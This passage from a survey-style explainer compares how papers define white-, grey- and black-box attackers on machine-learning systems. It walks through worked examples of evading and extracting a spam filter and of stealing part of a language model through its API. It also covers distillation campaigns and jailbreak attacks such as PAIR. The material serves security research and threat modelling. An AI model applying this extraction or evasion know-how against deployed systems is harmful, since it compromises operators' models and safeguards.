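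Their black-box attacker has minimal knowledge and sometimes none. This attacker may be able to query the model but has no other information about how it was trained. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks the most practical, since they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have. Everything in between is grey-box, and the examples they give are quite different from one another:

- an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters
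- an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data
- an attacker who knows the features and has data distributed identically to the training data

One of NIST's stated aims is to standardise terminology, but neither the 2025 edition's glossary nor the one in the earlier edition, NIST (2024), has an entry for any of the three labels. The 2025 glossary does define query access. The 2025 edition defines the labels only in its chapter on predictive AI, meaning systems that classify inputs or forecast values. Its chapter on generative AI, which covers chatbots, has sections on the attacker's goals and capabilities but none on the attacker's knowledge.

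*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is written for a narrower audience, researchers who test defences against evasion attacks. It defines white-box access as complete knowledge of the model and its parameters, and black-box access as no knowledge of the model. Black-box attackers can still differ in what they have. They may be limited to a certain number of queries, may see probabilities or only the predicted class, and may even have the training data. The paper has no grey-box category.

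| | Biggio and Roli | Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | D, X, f and w | the full system, including D and any defences | the model and its parameters |
| Grey-box | some components exact, others estimated | anything in between | not used |
| Black-box | all four components inexact | minimal knowledge or none | no knowledge of the model, but possibly D |
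| Is the defence included? | it has no place in the tuple | yes, for white-box | the attacker always knows how it works |

The biggest disagreement is over the training data. Biggio and Roli, like NIST, require a white-box attacker to have it. For Carlini and colleagues, a white-box attacker may lack the data and a black-box attacker may have it. Their wording is not entirely consistent, because they also describe a white-box evaluation as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of "the underlying system", which a strict reader could take to include the data.

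Definitions also differ on whether a black-box attacker knows about the defence. Carlini and colleagues start from Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. They think it unreasonable to expect a defence to stay secret, "even in black-box threat models". If the spam filter has a spelling corrector, their black-box spammer has no access to the weights but knows that the corrector exists and how it works. Under NIST's definition, a black-box spammer might not know that the corrector exists.

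As a result, the phrase "zero knowledge" also has conflicting meanings. Biggio and Roli use it for an attacker with no exact information about the model, while Carlini and colleagues use it for an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying such an attacker, and a defence that withstands one has met only the bare minimum.

They do let a defender keep a small secret, provided that the defender can easily replace it if it leaks and an attacker with query access cannot work it out. A fixed number added to the model's output fails the second condition. If the spam filter returned its scores and its operator secretly added 0.3 to each one, a spammer who had the weights would expect 1 for a message containing "prize" and "click", see 1.3, and know the secret after one query. Fresh random noise for each message would be acceptable, as long as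 the attacker knows how the operator generates it.

A model's weights are a poor secret by the first condition. Replacing a leaked password takes a minute, but replacing leaked weights may take a new training run, and the new model may share many of the old one's weaknesses. Someone testing a defence therefore has good reason to assume that the attacker already has the weights.

### Three spammers and one filter

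The four-word filter, which blocks any message that scores above 0, shows what these differences in knowledge mean for an attack:

score = 2 × prize + 1 × click − 1.5 × meeting − 0.5 × invoice − 2

Three spammers each want to deliver a message that contains "prize" and "click". They can add words but cannot remove or misspell existing ones, and they cannot send a test message first.

The first spammer knows the weights and adds "meeting", the word with the most negative weight. The score falls from 1 to −0.5 and the message gets through.

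The second spammer knows the four words and knows that the filter is linear, but has neither the training messages nor the weights. In Biggio and Roli's notation this is (D̂, X, f, ŵ). The spammer collects other mail and trains a surrogate on it:

surrogate score = 1.8 × prize + 1.1 × click − 0.6 × meeting − 1.2 × invoice − 2

The surrogate is a good copy of the real filter by most standards. Its weights all have the right sign, and it agrees with the filter on fourteen of the sixteen possible combinations of words, but the two it gets wrong are the ones that matter to the spammer here.

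| Words added | Surrogate score | Real score | What the real filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 | 1 | blocks |
| meeting | 0.3 | −0.5 | delivers |
| invoice | −0.3 | 0.5 | blocks |
| meeting and invoice | −0.9 | −1 | delivers |

On the surrogate, adding "invoice" lowers the message's score from 0.9 to −0.3. The spammer adds the word, but the real filter gives the message a score of 0.5 and blocks it. The surrogate's scores also wrongly indicate that "meeting" would fail, when it is the only word that would have worked alone. An error like this could easily come from the data if, for example, the collected mail is from an accounting firm, where "invoice" is a much stronger sign of legitimate mail than it is among the filter's own users.

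If the second spammer had added both words, the surrogate score would have been −0.9, far enough below zero to leave room for error, and the real filter would have delivered the message. Biggio and colleagues advise attackers in general to aim for an input that the model gets wrong with high confidence, rather than one that only just crosses the boundary. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, report wide agreement that such attacks transfer better, although they require larger changes to the input.

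The third spammer does not know the word list. The spammer can infer from the task that the filter probably uses the text of the message, and can guess that office words look legitimate, but "agenda", "regards" and "Tuesday" would all leave the score at 1. Suppose the spammer has a list of 500 office words that includes both "meeting" and "invoice". Adding one word at random succeeds one time in 500. Fifty random words include "meeting" one time in ten. Adding all 500 is sure to work, but it buries the advertisement in office vocabulary. The spammer could also train a surrogate on those 500 words, which might move "meeting" up the list, but much of what the surrogate learned would concern words that the real filter doesn't use.

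So this spammer can make up for missing knowledge with a larger change. Huang, Joseph and colleagues found the same trade-off when they poisoned SpamBayes, a real spam filter, to make it block so much legitimate mail that its user would switch it off. An attacker who knew only the victim's language could send spam containing a whole dictionary. An attacker who also knew which words were common in email could use a much smaller dictionary, and it worked at least as well.

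If the surrogate's weights for "meeting" and "invoice" had been swapped, the second spammer would have picked the right word and done just as well as the first, so the example doesn't show that surrogates usually fail.

The third spammer would be black-box under all three sources' definitions. The second is grey-box under Biggio and Roli's definition and probably under NIST's, but fits neither of Carlini and colleagues' categories well, because this spammer knows the kind of model and its features but not its parameters. For the first spammer, the three definitions give the same label only if the spammer has also seen the training messages, even though knowing the weights and the words was enough to get the message through.

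### Public weights and undisclosed training data

Developers often publish a model's weights without its training data. Anyone who downloads such an "open-weight" model has its parameters, its architecture and the code that prepares its inputs. Their knowledge is roughly (D̂, X, f, w), though f may also need a hat if the developer has kept the training procedure secret.

None of Biggio and Roli's four named settings fits this attacker. Perfect knowledge would include the exact training data, which this attacker lacks. Limited knowledge fits only in the broad sense, since their usual grey-box attacker doesn't have the weights. NIST calls this attacker grey-box, giving "the model and its parameters but not the training data" as an example of grey-box knowledge. Carlini and colleagues would call it white-box. Biggio would have agreed with them in 2013, when he and his co-authors defined perfect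 knowledge as knowing the feature space, the type of classifier and the trained model, without requiring the training data.

Whether the missing data matter depends on the attack, and the mathematics shows where. Demontis and colleagues write evasion with known parameters as a search for an altered input x′:

choose x′ to maximise loss(y, x′, w), with x′ no further than ε from x

Here x is the original input, y is its correct class and ε is the largest change allowed. The formula does not include the training data, so an attacker who has downloaded the model can run the same attack as someone who also has every training example.

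Poisoning has a second search inside the first. In a simplified form of the version by Muñoz-González and colleagues, the attacker looks for a set of planted examples, P:

choose P to maximise loss(V, w′), where w′ minimises the training objective on D and P together

V is a set of clean examples on which the attacker wants the model to do badly, and w′ is the model's parameters after training on the poisoned data. This time the formula includes D, because the effect of a planted example depends on the other data the model trains on.

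The straight-line model used earlier, with the examples (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), illustrates this. Training on ten copies of each example would give exactly the same line. Suppose an attacker then plants one false example, (1, 5), and the operator retrains the model. The whole line moves up by 1 if there were three original examples, but by only about 0.13 if there were thirty. An attacker who knows only the two published parameters cannot tell which will happen, and so does not know how many false examples to plant.

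Researchers who study poisoning have therefore had to state what the attacker knows about the training data. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* assumes that the attacker has the training data, which it acknowledges is generally unrealistic but justifies as a worst case. It suggests that in practice an attacker could use a surrogate dataset drawn from the same distribution. With an open-weight model, a poisoning attack would target the developer's next version or a version that somebody else fine-tunes.

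Membership inference creates a different problem for any definition that includes the training data, D. The attacker never has the full list of training records, so under Biggio and Roli's definition they could never be white-box, even if they knew every weight.

Data can also help with evasion, but it doesn't have to be the training data. Biggio and colleagues found that an attack that only follows the slope of the score can get stuck in a region with no real examples. To prevent this, they added a term that pulls the altered input towards known legitimate examples. The attacker needs only a reasonable sample of legitimate inputs for this, which could be the contents of an ordinary inbox if the target is a spam filter.

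The label works best when applied to an attacker and an attack together. An attacker with an open-weight model is then white-box for an evasion attack, which needs only the parameters, and grey-box for a poisoning attack, which also needs the data. NIST comes close to this in practice. It lists the 2013 attacks by Biggio, Szegedy and their colleagues as white-box evasion, although these attacks do not need the training data. An attacker who is grey-box by NIST's definition of knowledge can therefore carry out attacks that NIST lists as white-box.

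In 2006, before the term "open-weight" was in use, Barreno and colleagues were worried about intrusion detectors that apply the same rules everywhere. They noted that an attacker with access to a public copy can check that an intrusion will pass before trying it on anyone else who uses the same detector. This works only if the other deployments are the same. If a company adds an undisclosed input filter to a public model, the attacker is no longer white-box by NIST's definition, even for evasion, because that definition includes knowledge of the defences.

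## Why query access is different from knowledge

A spammer who can send test messages to a mail server and see which ones arrive may have no idea how its filter works. Another spammer may have a stolen copy of the filter's weights but no way to send test messages to the server. A threat model should therefore list what an attacker can do, such as query the filter, separately from what the attacker knows, such as its weights.

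Vassilev and colleagues count query access among the attacker's capabilities and treat knowledge separately. Others merge the two. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), for example, lists the knowledge of an attacker who copies a model as "Black-box (query access)". That label describes what the attacker can do, but not whether they know the model's architecture or have similar data.

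The same distinction applies to training data. Someone who marks their own advertisements as "not spam" adds examples to the filter's training data without seeing anyone else's mail, while an employee who can read the whole dataset may be unable to change any labels. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) includes this distinction in its threat model. The attacker falsifies sensor readings in a water distribution system to hide a problem from an anomaly detector. In one version the attacker can read every sensor but change only some of them, and in another the attacker can read only the sensors they can change.

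### Grades of query access

Some attackers cannot query the target. For this reason, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), a report on a contest that Google Brain organised, splits the black-box setting in two. In "black box with probing", the attacker can submit inputs and observe outputs, and may or may not know the architecture. In "black box without probing", the attacker has to prepare inputs that fool most models and hope that they also fool the target.

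An attacker may also know a lot about a system but avoid querying it for fear of being detected. In the water systems, a test query would mean showing suspicious readings to a live detector, which might raise the alarm. The black-box attacker of Erba and colleagues therefore gets no labels or scores, and knows only that the detector uses deep learning, but has plenty of data on the plant's normal behaviour from eavesdropping on the sensors. The researchers used such data to train a neural network that turns abnormal readings into normal-looking ones, and the altered readings fooled three types of detector.

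The output a model returns matters to attackers who can query it. A classifier may return only its chosen label, or scores as well. Vassilev and colleagues call evasion attacks that use scores "score-based" and those that use only labels "decision-based". A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Some services return only the text, while others also return the logarithms of some of these probabilities, known as log-probabilities.

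Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, define three levels of access for testing language-model defences:

- **Whitebox.** The attacker has the architecture and parameters, can observe the model's internal states, and can calculate how any output would change with the input.
- **Blackbox (with logits).** The attacker can submit any input and receives scores for all possible classes or tokens.
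- **Blackbox (generation only).** The attacker can submit any input but sees only the final text or label.

They assume a large amount of computing power at every level. None of the three levels fits an attacker who cannot query, like the one in the water system. Adding that case and dividing the others more finely gives five grades:

| What the attacker sees | Spam filter | Language model |
|---|---|---|
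| Nothing | cannot send a test message | cannot use the service |
| A label | delivered or blocked | answered or refused |
| Generated text | does not apply | the full reply |
| Some scores | a rounded score | log-probabilities of a few tokens |
| All scores | the exact score | a score for every token |

Nasr and colleagues put labels and text on the same level, but text can reveal far more. A "delivered or blocked" label carries at most one bit. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to about 17 bits, and a reply may contain hundreds of tokens. Actual text carries much less than that maximum because much of it is predictable, but one reply can still reveal far more than one label.

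Recent papers disagree about what commercial services return. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), many leading models, including Google's Gemini and several from OpenAI, provide scores for the twenty most likely tokens. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most providers now give the log-probability of only the token the model produced at each step. A paper that assumes "black-box access to a commercial model" could mean either level of access.

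The number of queries matters as well. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box evasion attacks can succeed with relatively few, typically under 1,000. Whether an attacker can send that many depends partly on whether anyone is monitoring them. A spammer who opens a mailbox with the same provider can probably send it a few test messages without attracting attention, but a thousand near-identical ones might get the account closed. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it unobserved, as often as their hardware allows. Having the parameters therefore allows unlimited queries to the model itself, but not to any input filter or hidden prompt that a company has added.

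### Recovering the spam filter from its answers

Suppose the mail server reports the exact score of every message. A spammer knows that the four-word filter is linear and which words it uses, but none of the weights. Five messages are enough to find them:

| Message | Score | What the spammer works out |
|---|---|---|
| empty | −2 | constant = −2 |
| prize | 0 | weight of "prize" = 0 + 2 = 2 |
| click | −1 | weight of "click" = −1 + 2 = 1 |
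| meeting | −3.5 | weight of "meeting" = −3.5 + 2 = −1.5 |
| invoice | −2.5 | weight of "invoice" = −2.5 + 2 = −0.5 |

The spammer now has all five parameters, as if they had stolen the file. A linear filter with 1,000 words would take 1,001 queries. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that the problem is general by making close copies of linear models, decision trees and small neural networks with a moderate number of queries, as *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) recounts.

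Queries can also reveal the features. Any word that isn't on the filter's list leaves the score at −2, so a spammer who doesn't know the list could test 10,000 common words one at a time. If the list's four words are among them, the spammer can learn both the list and the weights from 10,001 messages.

This works only because the filter is linear. If "prize" and "click" together could count for more than the sum of their weights, the spammer would have to test combinations. Four words have only sixteen combinations, but 1,000 words have so many that the number is 302 digits long. The attacker's prior knowledge can therefore determine whether a plan takes a thousand queries or more than anyone could send. The spammer can check the assumption with one more message. If the filter is linear, a message with all four words must score 2 + 1 − 1.5 − 0.5 − 2 = −1, and any other result would show that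 the spammer's model is wrong.

Now suppose the server reveals only whether a message arrives. The filter blocks a message with "prize" and "click". The spammer adds "meeting", sends it again, and it gets through. That one query achieved the spammer's goal without revealing any weights. The spammer learns only that "meeting" lowers the score enough, which would also be true if its weight were −15 instead of −1.5.

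Testing all sixteen combinations would not reveal the weights either. Doubling all five parameters doubles every score but leaves every label the same, so the spammer cannot tell the real filter from the doubled one using labels alone. A label gives the spammer only an inequality, where a score would give an equation. For other models, the difference is often in how many queries the attacker needs. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that scores carry more information per query, but that attackers may still be able to copy a model from labels alone with more queries.

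### A surrogate trained on labels

An attacker who cannot work out the target's weights may be able to train a surrogate that is similar enough. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) tested this with an attacker who could see only the target's output labels, not its parameters or training data.

The researchers uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online service that automatically trained a neural network on them. The network was about 95% accurate, and the service did not reveal its architecture or parameters. The simulated attacker started with 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The service labelled these digits, and the attacker trained a surrogate model on the labels. The attacker then repeatedly generated new images, chosen to show where the target's decisions changed, and used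 the service's labels for them to improve the surrogate. By the end, there were 6,400 images.

An attacker's surrogate can be useful even if it is far from a faithful copy of the target. One surrogate classified digits with only 67% accuracy, but when the researchers altered test images to fool it, the MetaMind network misclassified 78.72% of them. Another surrogate, which started from 150 standard test images, reached 81.20% accuracy, and the images altered using it fooled the target 84.24% of the time.

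*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports attacks on models hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered inputs. The attacks required querying labels for only 800 inputs.

These experiments were easier than an attack on a company's own product. The models belonged to the researchers' own accounts, and recognising handwritten digits is a simple task. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that customers were meant to train the Google service on their own data, whereas Google had trained its ready-made image classifier on large amounts of its own data. The changes to the images were also large, up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, although people could still read the digits. Vassilev and colleagues describe the queries as score-based, but Papernot and colleagues state that their attacker saw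 only labels.

An attacker with query access can search for a successful input directly on the target instead of training a surrogate. Kurakin and colleagues explain that this usually takes longer for each input but avoids the initial work of training. It may suit an attacker who needs only a few inputs. One who needs thousands would do better to train a surrogate on the target's answers, then use it without sending further queries.

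### How much of a large model its interface reveals

No one can recover a large language model the way the spammer recovered the filter. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains why earlier methods for making near-exact copies work only on small networks. Those methods depend on changing the input by tiny amounts, which is impractical when the input consists of tokens, and they cannot handle several standard parts of a language model. Large language models are also far larger than any model researchers had copied, and the services that provide them return numbers with limited precision.

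Another obstacle would remain even with unlimited queries. If one layer doubles a number and the next halves it, the output is the same as if neither had changed it, so an attacker cannot tell from the output which version the model uses. Ashby made the same point about relay networks in 1956. Carlini and colleagues prove that, for the usual kind of language model, this ambiguity makes it impossible to determine the last layer's exact weights from the model's outputs.

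The researchers did recover that layer, apart from the ambiguity. The last layer calculates a score for every token, perhaps 100,000 in all, from a much shorter list of internal numbers, whose length is called the hidden dimension. Because the scores all come from this short list, they can vary in only a limited number of independent ways, and this pattern reveals the hidden dimension and the layer's weights. For less than $20, the researchers recovered the last layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, which have hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 models, and OpenAI confirmed the numbers.

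The attack used an option that let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. It also worked when the service returned no log-probabilities, but then needed about 3.7 queries for each score instead of 0.25. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer, and wrote that it "slightly reduces the degree to which the model is a complete 'blackbox'".

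Ellis and colleagues asked in 2026 what an attacker could still learn after these restrictions. Their method uses one log-probability per token and the service's response time to estimate the model's size, but it recovers no weights. On 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, their estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average, and four were exactly right. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, their estimates of the number of layers and the total number of parameters were off by about 53%.

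The method is also expensive. A typical target takes about 400 billion tokens, or $400,000 at one dollar per million, and the method costs 12 to 190 times as much as the 2024 attack. The restrictions made this information much more expensive to obtain and less accurate, but did not block it completely. The timing estimates may also be less reliable on real services, since Ellis and colleagues have not tested them across different server set-ups.

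Ellis and colleagues call their attack black-box, but it uses response time, which is a side channel. A cryptographer would call an attacker who uses a side channel grey-box. Carlini and colleagues had explicitly excluded timing from their threat model.

Theorists are trying to recover parts of the network beyond the last layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) examines what can be learned from the outputs about the layer beneath the last one. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover the weights of attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens, but only in a simplified setting with no immediate practical implications. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) notes that earlier proofs of efficient extraction assume access to the probabilities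 of all tokens, which most services do not provide.

### Copying what a model can do

Many attackers don't need the weights. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a copy that gives the same output as the original on every input from one that performs as well on some task. Attackers can pursue the weaker goal through distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is also a standard, legitimate way for developers to make smaller versions of their own models.

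Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation that named six companies and put the total at billions of tokens. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published the same month, describes people who extracted a model's hidden reasoning only by interacting with it.

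These accounts come from the accusers, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much ability the copies gained. The accounts still show what attackers can do with query access at scale. None of these campaigns required the target's architecture, parameters or training data.

Distillation campaigns also show that attackers who query a model risk being noticed. Anthropic says a single prompt from such a campaign can look harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts form a recognisable pattern. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Such methods can make an attack much less effective without changing what the attackers know about the model.

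### "Black-box" as a starting point

A spammer who knows neither the filter's words nor its weights is black-box under all the main definitions. If the server returns scores, the same spammer can learn both by sending 10,001 messages, and then lacks only the training data. For an evasion attack, that is as good as having the weights from the start. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) describes how someone who has copied a model through queries can use the copy to prepare evasion attacks or to recover training data.

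"Black-box" therefore describes an attacker's starting point. How much they can learn from there depends on the model, the grade of access and the number of queries they can afford or risk. They can learn every weight of the small filter, but with a large commercial language model they may get only rough estimates of its size, or a copy of some of its abilities.

An operator can withdraw query access at any time, but the attacker keeps whatever they have already learned. If the mail server stops returning scores, the spammer still has the weights, which stay correct until someone changes the filter.

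## Where papers use the same label for different attackers

Researchers noticed early that the labels were unreliable. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the written version of a talk at a security workshop, complained that papers use "black box" inconsistently and allow their attackers different amounts of access. A slide headed "Fifty Shades of Gray Box Attacks" set out what a reader needs to know:

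- Does the attacker know the task, including the possible inputs and outputs and what mistakes cost the defender?
- Does the attacker know the learning algorithm, and details of it such as the architecture?
- Does the attacker know the parameters?
- Can the attacker send test inputs, and do the answers contain only the chosen class or also the probabilities?

The list has no question about the training data, although the standard definitions disagree about that more than anything else.

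Goodfellow also asked authors to say who moves first. Suppose a spammer commits to writing "pr1ze" in every message. The filter's operator can collect some of those messages, train on them and block later ones. If the operator has to release the filter first, the spammer can study it and look for messages that still get through. Goodfellow considered the defender's task easy when the attacker moves first and extremely difficult when the defender does. Websites that use text CAPTCHAs, distorted words meant to keep out automated programs, are a real example of attackers who have to move first, since they are trying to fool neural networks. Neural networks have been able to read these CAPTCHAs since 2013.

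A white-box attacker has the finished model, so the defence must have been built before the attack. The term "black-box" doesn't specify which came first. Researchers who prepare a set of altered images, design a defence that stops them and then report "black-box robustness" have tested only the easy case, in which the attacker can't adapt to the defence.

### Grey-box, from nearly everything to nearly nothing

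Ramirez and colleagues describe the strongest grey-box attacker in the literature, who may know everything except the defence, including the features, architecture, parameters and training data. They explain that researchers use this setting to test defences. On the spam filter, this attacker would know all five weights but not about the spelling corrector.

In other surveys, the attacker knows far less. *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graph* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020), which covers models that learn from networks of linked records, gives the example of an attacker who knows only the architecture. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) allows the attacker to know the architecture, the parameters of some layers, or both.

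*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) usually uses "grey-box" for an attacker who knows which features a malware detector or similar product monitors. But it also uses the term for an attacker who sees the outputs of hidden layers, or who sees confidence scores as well as labels. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) calls an attacker who sees confidence scores black-box. *Security Matters* (2018) had already pointed out that the model returns only a label in some black-box papers and partial scores in others. If a mail provider starts reporting confidence scores, its attackers therefore change from black-box to grey-box under the 2021 survey but remain black-box under the 2023 one.

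Guesmi and colleagues use "grey-box" for attacks that transfer from one model to another, which describes the attacker's method but not what the attacker knows. Their black-box attacker trains a substitute model on the target's answers, uses the substitute to produce altered images, and then uses those images against the target. This is also a transfer attack, so it fits both categories.

"Grey-box" has another meaning in work on image generators. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing a little at each step. In *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the grey-box attacker extracts the unfinished output at every step but does not have the model's parameters, while the black-box attacker sees only the final picture.

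With language models, the line between grey-box and black-box can depend on whether the attacker uses the target's answers. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a grey-box attacker as one who lacks the parameters but can observe the model's responses or behaviour, and a black-box attacker as one who has only input access. Yet some of the black-box attacks it lists query the target frequently and use the results to improve the prompts.

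*Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar rule to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. An attack that calls the target's interface while building the prompt is grey-box, and a reusable prompt template is black-box. This makes PAIR, which uses one language model to rewrite prompts until another produces such content, a grey-box attack, although the paper that introduced it has "Black Box" in its title. Papernot and colleagues' attack on MetaMind would also be grey-box under this rule.

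### Black-box with data, with queries or with neither

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) divides black-box attackers into three kinds. A non-adaptive attacker can sample data from the training distribution but never queries the target. An adaptive attacker knows nothing about how the model was trained but can submit any input and read the label it returns. The survey compares this to a chosen-plaintext attack in cryptography. A strict attacker can collect inputs and their outputs but cannot choose the inputs, like a codebreaker who has intercepted some messages along with their encrypted versions.

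In the spam filter example, the non-adaptive attacker has a collection of similar mail, the adaptive attacker has an account on the server, and the strict attacker can only watch which of other people's messages arrive. The only thing they have in common is that none of them has the filter's weights.

The survey does not apply its own categories consistently. In a summary table, black-box attackers observe the outputs for inputs they have probed, which excludes the non-adaptive kind. The survey also lists the model-copying attack by Tramèr and colleagues as non-adaptive in one place and strict in another. That attack sends inputs to the target and solves equations from the outputs, so the adaptive category seems to fit it best.

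Some researchers have also used "black-box" for an attack that takes no account of the defence. In *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020) object that testing against such an attack shows little about a defence's security, because it violates Kerckhoffs' principle. They give the example of MagNet, which rejects suspicious images and cleans up the rest before classification. Its designers tested it only on images prepared without knowledge of it, and other researchers later defeated it with an attack whose objective included evading its detectors.

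*Divided We Fall* (2025) still uses "black-box" for attackers who can submit inputs and see outputs but, unlike Carlini and colleagues' black-box attackers, do not know whether there is a defence.

### White-box with and without the training data

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, defines a white-box attacker as someone who knows the model's architecture and parameters. *Divided We Fall*, which appeared four months later, adds full knowledge of the training data. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) also includes the training data, and Ramirez and colleagues include both the training data and the defence.

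An author's definition of white-box access affects whether the attacker seems realistic. *Divided We Fall* states that attackers cannot get white-box access in the real world, while Wei and colleagues call it common because anyone can download open models. These statements conflict less than they appear to, because Wei and colleagues do not mention the training data in their definition, and open models often come without it.

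### The newest surveys

Two surveys from 2026 still describe grey-box attackers differently. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) covers language models that also process images, audio or video. Its grey-box attacker "may" have access to one component, such as the part that turns images into numbers, or to the training distribution. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) covers agents, which are language models that call tools and take actions. Its examples of grey-box knowledge are the architecture, the training regime, logs and documentation.

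Attackers who target agents may or may not know what tools the agent can use, a distinction the older definitions did not need to cover. Jain and colleagues treat knowledge of an agent's rules for choosing tools as grey-box. Hossain and colleagues do not mention tools in any of their three definitions, although knowing that an agent has a tool for deleting files would help an attacker who wants it to delete one.

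Jain and colleagues also list one poisoning attack, Shadowcast, under all three labels. This may be correct, because researchers can test the same attack in several settings. But the survey labels poisoning white-box or grey-box according to what the attacker can change, and black-box according to what the attacker knows. It counts poisoning as white-box when the attacker has access to the data or fine-tuning pipeline, grey-box when the attacker has limited control over the data, and black-box when the attacker does not know the final model.

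### The definitions side by side

| Paper | Year | Label | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramirez and colleagues | 2021 | grey-box | possibly everything except the defence | not stated |
| *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* | 2023 | grey-box | the architecture, some layers' parameters, or both | not stated |
| Chen and colleagues | 2020 | grey-box | a limited amount, for example only the architecture | not stated |
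| Hossain and colleagues | 2026 | grey-box | for example the architecture, training regime or logs | not stated |
| Jain and colleagues | 2026 | grey-box | possibly one component or the training distribution | not stated |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | 2021 | grey-box | usually the features | labels, and sometimes scores or hidden-layer outputs |
| Guesmi and colleagues | 2023 | grey-box | not stated; the attack transfers from another model | not stated |
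| Wei and colleagues | 2025 | grey-box | not the parameters | the output of every generation step |
| Li and colleagues | 2025 | grey-box | not the parameters | the model's responses or behaviour |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | grey-box | not stated | calls to the target's interface |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | black-box | nothing about the model's internals | nothing while preparing the prompt |
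| Chakraborty and colleagues | 2018 | black-box, non-adaptive | the training distribution | nothing |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | 2018 | black-box, adaptive | nothing about the training | any input, for its label |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | 2018 | black-box, strict | perhaps not even the training distribution | nothing, but sees others' inputs and outputs |
| Ge and colleagues | 2020 | black-box | not stated | any input, for its output |
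| Guesmi and colleagues | 2023 | black-box | little or nothing about the architecture and parameters | any input, for a label or score |
| *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* | 2021 | black-box | nothing | labels, with or without probabilities |
| *Divided We Fall* | 2025 | black-box | nothing, not even whether there is a defence | any input, for its output |
| *Beyond Vulnerabilities* | 2025 | white-box | the architecture and parameters | not needed |
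| *Divided We Fall* | 2025 | white-box | the architecture, parameters and training data | not needed |
| Ramirez and colleagues | 2021 | white-box | the model, its features, the training data and the defence | not needed |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | 2021 | white-box | the architecture and even the hyperparameters | not needed |

Papers also use different labels for the same attacker. One such attacker trains a surrogate on similar data, prepares an attack on it and never queries the target. Chakraborty and colleagues call this attacker non-adaptive black-box, Kurakin and colleagues call the setting "black box without probing", and Guesmi and colleagues call the attack grey-box. Chen and colleagues report another name, "no-box", for attacks through a surrogate. They add that a no-box attack becomes a white-box attack once the attacker has a good surrogate, because the attacker knows everything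 about the surrogate.

### Translucent and transparent boxes

Ge and colleagues coined "translucent-box" for an attacker who knows the architecture, the defence, the training algorithm and the distribution of the training data, but not the exact parameters. Other researchers had called such attackers black-box. Ge and colleagues gave two reasons for separating them from attackers who have only query access. The first is that a model is not really a black box to someone who knows its architecture and training algorithm. The second is that the attacks work differently, since translucent-box attackers train surrogate models, while attackers with only query access send the target many queries.

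They consider the translucent-box attacker realistic, especially in academic work, because published papers usually describe the architecture, training process, defence and exact dataset. Anyone who reads such a paper knows these details, whether or not they can query the model.

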